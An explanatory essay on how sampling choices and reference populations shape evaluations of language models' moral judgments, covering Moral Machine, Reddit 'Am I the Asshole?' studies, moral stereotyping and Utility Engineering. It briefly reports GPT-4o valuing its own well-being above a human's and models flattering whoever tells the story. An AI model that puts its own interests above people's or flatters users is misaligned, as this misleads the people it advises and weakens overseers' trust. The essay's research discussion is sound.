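Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 90% of A but only 10% of B find an act acceptable. If an evaluator pools the groups, 50% of the reference population accepts the act. A model that accepts it in half of its answers deviates by zero from the pooled population but by 0.4 from each group.

Now suppose that A supplies 80% of the sample, perhaps because its members spend more time online. The pooled share rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A model that thinks like A has a deviation of 0.16, and one that thinks like B has a deviation of 0.64. If *a* is A's share of the sample, the two deviations are:

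Model like A: 0.8 × (1 − a)

Model like B: 0.8 × a

An evaluator who flagged every deviation above 0.5 would flag the model that resembles B if A made up more than 62.5% of the sample, and the model that resembles A if A made up less than 37.5%. The mix of people sampled determines which model counts as abnormal, even though nobody in either group has changed their mind.

Pollsters correct lopsided samples by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. But first they have to decide which population the sample should represent. If A and B are countries and B has four times as many people as A, counting every person equally gives a pooled share of 26%, while counting every country equally gives 50%.

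### Differences between countries and languages

Many evaluators use the Moral Machine's human answers as a standard, but those answers contain disagreements of this kind. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their average choices in the driving dilemmas and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one consisted largely of Latin American countries. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern one. A model that gave little weight to age would therefore look less unusual next to the Eastern cluster than next to the worldwide average.

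The players also chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample does not represent the players' countries. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. The strong preference for sparing the young therefore came mainly from fairly young people, and few of the older people it would disadvantage took part.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested whether models' choices vary with language as people's vary with country. They wrote 460 short driving dilemmas in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They presented each dilemma's two options in both orders, which made 98,440 prompts, to 19 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They then compared the models' choices with those of Moral Machine players, matching each language to the places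 where people speak it.

Very few of the models closely matched people's choices overall. The match varied considerably between languages, but Jin and colleagues found no strong evidence that models did worse in languages with few speakers. They treat the human answers as a record of what people chose, not as a guide to what a car should do, because the answers contain culturally specific biases.

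Some of the variation between languages may have nothing to do with values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices can change when an evaluator relabels the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments are not robust. Translation changes far more of the prompt than relabeling does, so it may also change models' choices. Jin and colleagues controlled for the order of the options, but they also started each answer for the model with words saying that the car should save one side, which left little room to refuse.

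Prompting a model in a population's language is also a poor substitute for surveying that population. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's answers in several languages with two large international surveys of values. The answers varied with the language, but they did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. They were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, which psychologists call "WEIRD".

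### Differences within one country

A national sample can hide the same problem. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of dozens of groups of Americans. The models differed from these groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models without training on human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The groups whose views the models reflected least included people over 65 and widowed people.

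These results describe models that are now several years old, and most of the questions were about politics and daily life rather than right and wrong. They still show why a single American average can mislead. Training moved the models' answers away from those of some Americans and towards those of others, and whether this made the models deviate more or less from the average depended on how many people from each group were in the sample.

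### Split verdicts on everyday disputes

Russo and colleagues measured what happens when people disagree about a case. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. One poster asked about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. To make it harder for models to recall the original discussions, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post, then dropped every rewrite that it still identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

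Russo and colleagues asked each of ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The average gap between a model's acceptance rate and people's was about 0.25 for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and 0.28 for the Claude models. A per-model table in an earlier version of the paper gives a slightly lower gap, 0.23, for OpenAI's o1. Combining the answers of all ten models reduced the gap to 0.22.

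Models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the gap between models and people grew as people disagreed more. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap averaged about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the combined group. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behavior was acceptable.

The table gives three simple benchmarks for interpreting these figures. They are the expected gaps for a model that always sides with the majority, a model whose answers are evenly split on every dilemma, and the average commenter. Each is calculated from the midpoints of the dataset's five consensus bands, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, which contain almost equal numbers of dilemmas.

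| Consensus level | Always sides with the majority | Always evenly split | Average commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

An average gap of 0.25 could therefore come from a model that perfectly tracks majority opinion or from one that ignores the dilemmas and tosses a coin. Breaking the gap down by level of consensus distinguishes the two. The real models behaved more like the first, with a gap that grew with disagreement, as one would expect from anyone who has a view. They were also closer to the distribution of opinion than the average commenter was, even on the most divided questions.

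Russo and colleagues also found that the models' explanations concentrated on fewer values than people's did. They used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and, with help from human reviewers, sorted 3,783 expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often mentioned values such as inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children.

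This could mean models overlook things that matter to people. But the human explanations for each dilemma came from dozens of commenters, and any one of them would probably also have mentioned only a few values. To find out whether models are narrower than individuals, researchers could compare each model's explanations with a single person's across many dilemmas.

The forum's users are also an unusual reference population. Russo and colleagues describe them as active online and comfortable discussing personal matters in public. The forum is in English, so its judgments probably reflect Western, and especially Anglo-American, norms. A model that put a duty to one's parents above personal freedom might deviate from these commenters but agree with most people in another country. The final dilemmas may not be typical of the forum either, since only 7.2% of the posts remained after filtering.

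### Whether one answer to a divided question is a fault

When people disagree about a moral question, whether a model should give one answer depends on what the user asked. If someone asks what people think about refusing to pay for a brother's degree, a model that reports only one view makes a factual mistake. If the person asks whether they were wrong to refuse, one answer may be appropriate, since each commenter on the forum also gave one. A model that answered at random in proportion to public opinion would match the distribution of views, but it would give two people with the same problem opposite advice for no reason.

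A settled verdict is more suspicious if it doesn't come from the merits of the case. Russo and colleagues note that models tend to side with whoever tells the story, so they rewrote the posts in neutral terms. The remaining tendency to answer "acceptable" could still be flattery. An evaluator could check by having the brother describe the same dispute and ask whether *he* was wrong to expect the money. A model that called the refusal acceptable in the first version should not also call the brother's expectation fully justified in the second.

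Even a sincere and well-argued view can have too much influence if millions of people hear it. People who ask a chatbot usually read one opinion, rather than the dozens they would read after posting on the forum. Russo and colleagues therefore tested explanations that combined several perspectives. They showed 100 people five dilemmas each, with an ordinary explanation and a combined one. People rated the combined explanations as distinctly more pluralistic and about equally clear and useful, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. A model could also give its own verdict and add that many people disagree, without pretending to be neutral.

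### Matching the distribution

Evaluators can account for disagreement in several ways. A good method should not let the makeup of the sample determine whether group A or group B counts as abnormal. It should also work when a group's shared norm harms a minority within that group.

Suppose that 90% of a town's residents belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and that 95% of the majority and 5% of the minority say landlords may refuse to rent to members of the minority. Overall, 86% of residents endorse this norm (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86). The norm makes it hard for some residents to find a home, and most of the people who endorse it will never suffer from it.

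One option is to train or prompt a model so that its answers have the same distribution as people's. Russo and colleagues' version, *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, first counts how often commenters mention each value when discussing a topic such as family or money. For each answer, software draws a few values at random, with common ones more likely to be chosen, and the model uses them to judge the dilemma. The prompt doesn't include what people decided.

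This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08 and the share of mentions that went to the models' top ten values from 81.6% to 51.3%. On 300 dilemmas not used to develop the method, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11. In the most divided cases, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. That last figure is surprisingly low, because if a model had a one-half probability of accepting the behavior and answered 32 times, its share of acceptances would differ from one half by about 0.07 on average through chance alone. Unless the most divided dilemmas had many more judgments than the others, the result needs replication.

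Matching the distribution does not solve the problem of A and B. A model that matches a pool with equal numbers from each group is still 0.4 away from both, and a sample with more people from one group shifts the target toward that group. In the town, a model that matched public opinion would tell 86% of the landlords who consulted it that they may turn the minority away. It would tell the other 14% the opposite by chance, not because their tenants were in greater need.

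### Comparing the model with the user's own group

An evaluator could instead compare the answers each user gets with the views of that user's group. A model that accepted the act in 90% of its answers to members of A and 10% of its answers to members of B would then have zero deviation from both groups, whatever the makeup of the sample.

This requires models to know what different groups think. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, then compared the estimates with survey answers. The questionnaire covered care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

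*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the survey had 90,802 respondents and that the researchers adjusted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave 103,680 estimates in total. They overestimated people's moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers tested Llama models and Gemini Pro alongside the main study.

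The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and questioned the models in the same local languages, but the models still underestimated the moral values of people outside the West. A different questionnaire, covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern. Dolan notes that people answered the main survey online, so they may have been more educated and better connected than others in their countries. The GPT models are also old now, and newer ones may make better estimates.

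The study is about models' beliefs about other people, not the models' own moral judgments. A model could describe Moroccan opinion badly and still treat Moroccan users well. But if it tried to adapt its advice to a user's country, it would be relying on a stereotype. Dolan gives the example of a mental health chatbot that puts personal boundaries above family loyalty when advising someone from an East Asian culture. Assuming instead that everyone from East Asia puts family loyalty first would not help someone who did want firmer boundaries.

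People also belong to many groups. A user may be a young, religious doctor from Jakarta, and the average views of young people, religious people, doctors and Indonesians may all differ. Telling models more about the people they are imitating does not always help. When Russo and colleagues told models a commenter's likely age and gender, the models came no closer to the forum's judgments than the best models did without it.

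The more serious problem appears in the town. The table shows how two models would score if the evaluator used the whole town, the majority or the minority as the reference population.

| Reference population | Share who say landlords may refuse | Model that always says they may | Model that always says they may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 86% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Majority | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
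| Minority | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

To get a low score for every user, a model would have to tell most landlords from the majority that they may refuse and most tenants from the minority that landlords may not. The landlord makes the decision, so the tenant would hear that the refusal was wrong but still have nowhere to live. Following the norms of the user's group works better for choices that mainly affect the user, such as what to eat during a religious fast, than for choices about how to treat someone from another group.

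### Weighting deviations by consensus

A third response is to give deviations more weight when people agree. If *c* is the consensus level, the evaluator could multiply the deviation on each question by:

w = 2c − 1

The weight is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they all agree. The weighted average is the sum of the weighted deviations divided by the sum of the weights. On the five bands of Russo and colleagues' dataset, the model that always sides with the majority would score 0.17 and the one that is always evenly split would score 0.33, although both have a plain average of 0.25. The weighted score penalizes a model more for being split when people strongly agree than for taking a side when they disagree.

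If A and B each supply half of the sample, the consensus level is 0.5, so the question gets no weight and the evaluator flags neither model. That seems right for a dispute between two reasonable positions. But if A supplies 80% of the sample, the consensus level rises to 0.74 and the weight to 0.48. The weighted deviation is then about 0.08 for the model like A and 0.31 for the model like B, so the model like B still deviates four times as much.

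The method does worse in the town. The consensus level there is 0.86, so the weight is 0.72. The model that defends the minority has a weighted deviation of about 0.62, more than five times that of the model that accepts the practice. The penalty for defending a minority grows as the minority gets smaller, because the consensus level rises.

An evaluator could reduce this problem by counting a question only if most people in every group gave the same answer, not just a high share of people overall. Neither the dispute between A and B nor the question about landlords would then count. The evaluator would no longer flag the model that defended the tenants, but it would not flag the one that accepted their exclusion either. The evaluator also has to recognize the minority as a separate group, and the method fails if the minority's members have come to accept the norm that harms them.

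### Asking a deliberating body

Surveys record what people think before they have heard one another's reasons. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence and discuss a contested question before making recommendations. Evaluators could use the assembly's conclusions as the standard for judging a model's values. *Utility Engineering* proposes changing models' values to match those of an assembly, and tests the idea with a simulated one.

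They turned to an assembly after finding values in models that they considered unacceptable. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, some of which involved different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve for the value, or utility, that the model's choices implied for saving N lives:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Finding where two countries' curves reach the same height gives an exchange rate between lives. GPT-4o valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. The researchers also found that the model valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

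These ratios may make the preferences look stronger than they are. The curve is logarithmic, so it rises as much between 1 and 10 lives as between 100 and 1,000. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, a difference of only 2.3*a* between their values of *b* produces a tenfold exchange rate. The choices were also hypothetical. However, Oh and Demberg's concern about labels is less of a problem here, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options and found that GPT-4o's preferences stayed similar under different labels, wordings and languages.

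The researchers called unequal valuation of human life undesirable without first asking how much people value the lives of foreigners or of people with other beliefs. They were applying the principle that lives count equally, which doesn't require choosing a population to compare against.

Their remedy relied on opinion instead. For each question, they created six imaginary American citizens. They based characteristics such as age, occupation, income and state on census data, and assigned each citizen at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, generated each citizen's vote. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the split of votes on 10,196 questions. On 2,550 other questions, the smaller model's agreement with the majority of the imaginary citizens rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They also report that its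 political bias visibly decreased.

The 90.6% figure shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the new values were good. All the questions came from the same 373 outcomes, so the test mostly checked new pairings of those outcomes. The retrained model's reported results also don't include exchange rates between lives, so they don't show whether the training fixed the problem that prompted it.

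The members of the simulated assembly voted without discussion, which is the main feature of a real assembly, so the result was closer to a very small poll. Six people chosen at random from an evenly split population will produce a majority about 69% of the time, so the model would often learn to prefer one side of an evenly balanced dispute. The instructions also treated the parties unevenly, telling the model playing the citizens not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. All the citizens were American, so nobody represented the people of other countries whose lives the model had valued unequally.

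Using a model to simulate the citizens is a further weakness. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail warns social scientists against replacing human participants with language models, because the models do not capture human diversity. A simulated assembly of people from around the world would rely on models to represent the populations they describe worst.

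A real assembly with equal numbers from A and B could talk through the disagreement, which no formula can do. Its members might find that they disagree about a fact, such as whether the act hurts anyone, and settle it. They might also agree to leave the act to each person's conscience. If they still disagreed, the result of a vote would again depend on how many seats each group had.

In the town, six residents chosen at random would include nobody from the minority about 53% of the time. An assembly of 100 would have about ten minority members, who could describe what it is like to be turned away from every apartment. Some landlords might change their minds after hearing them, but the majority would still have enough votes to keep the practice.

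Organizers could reserve more seats for the minority, or set limits that no vote can override, such as a rule that landlords must treat tenants equally. The assembly could then decide questions within those limits, such as how much notice a landlord must give before ending a lease. In *Utility Engineering*, the principle that lives count equally could have served as such a limit, but the training did not enforce it. If the simulated citizens had voted to value American lives above others, the model would have learned to do the same.
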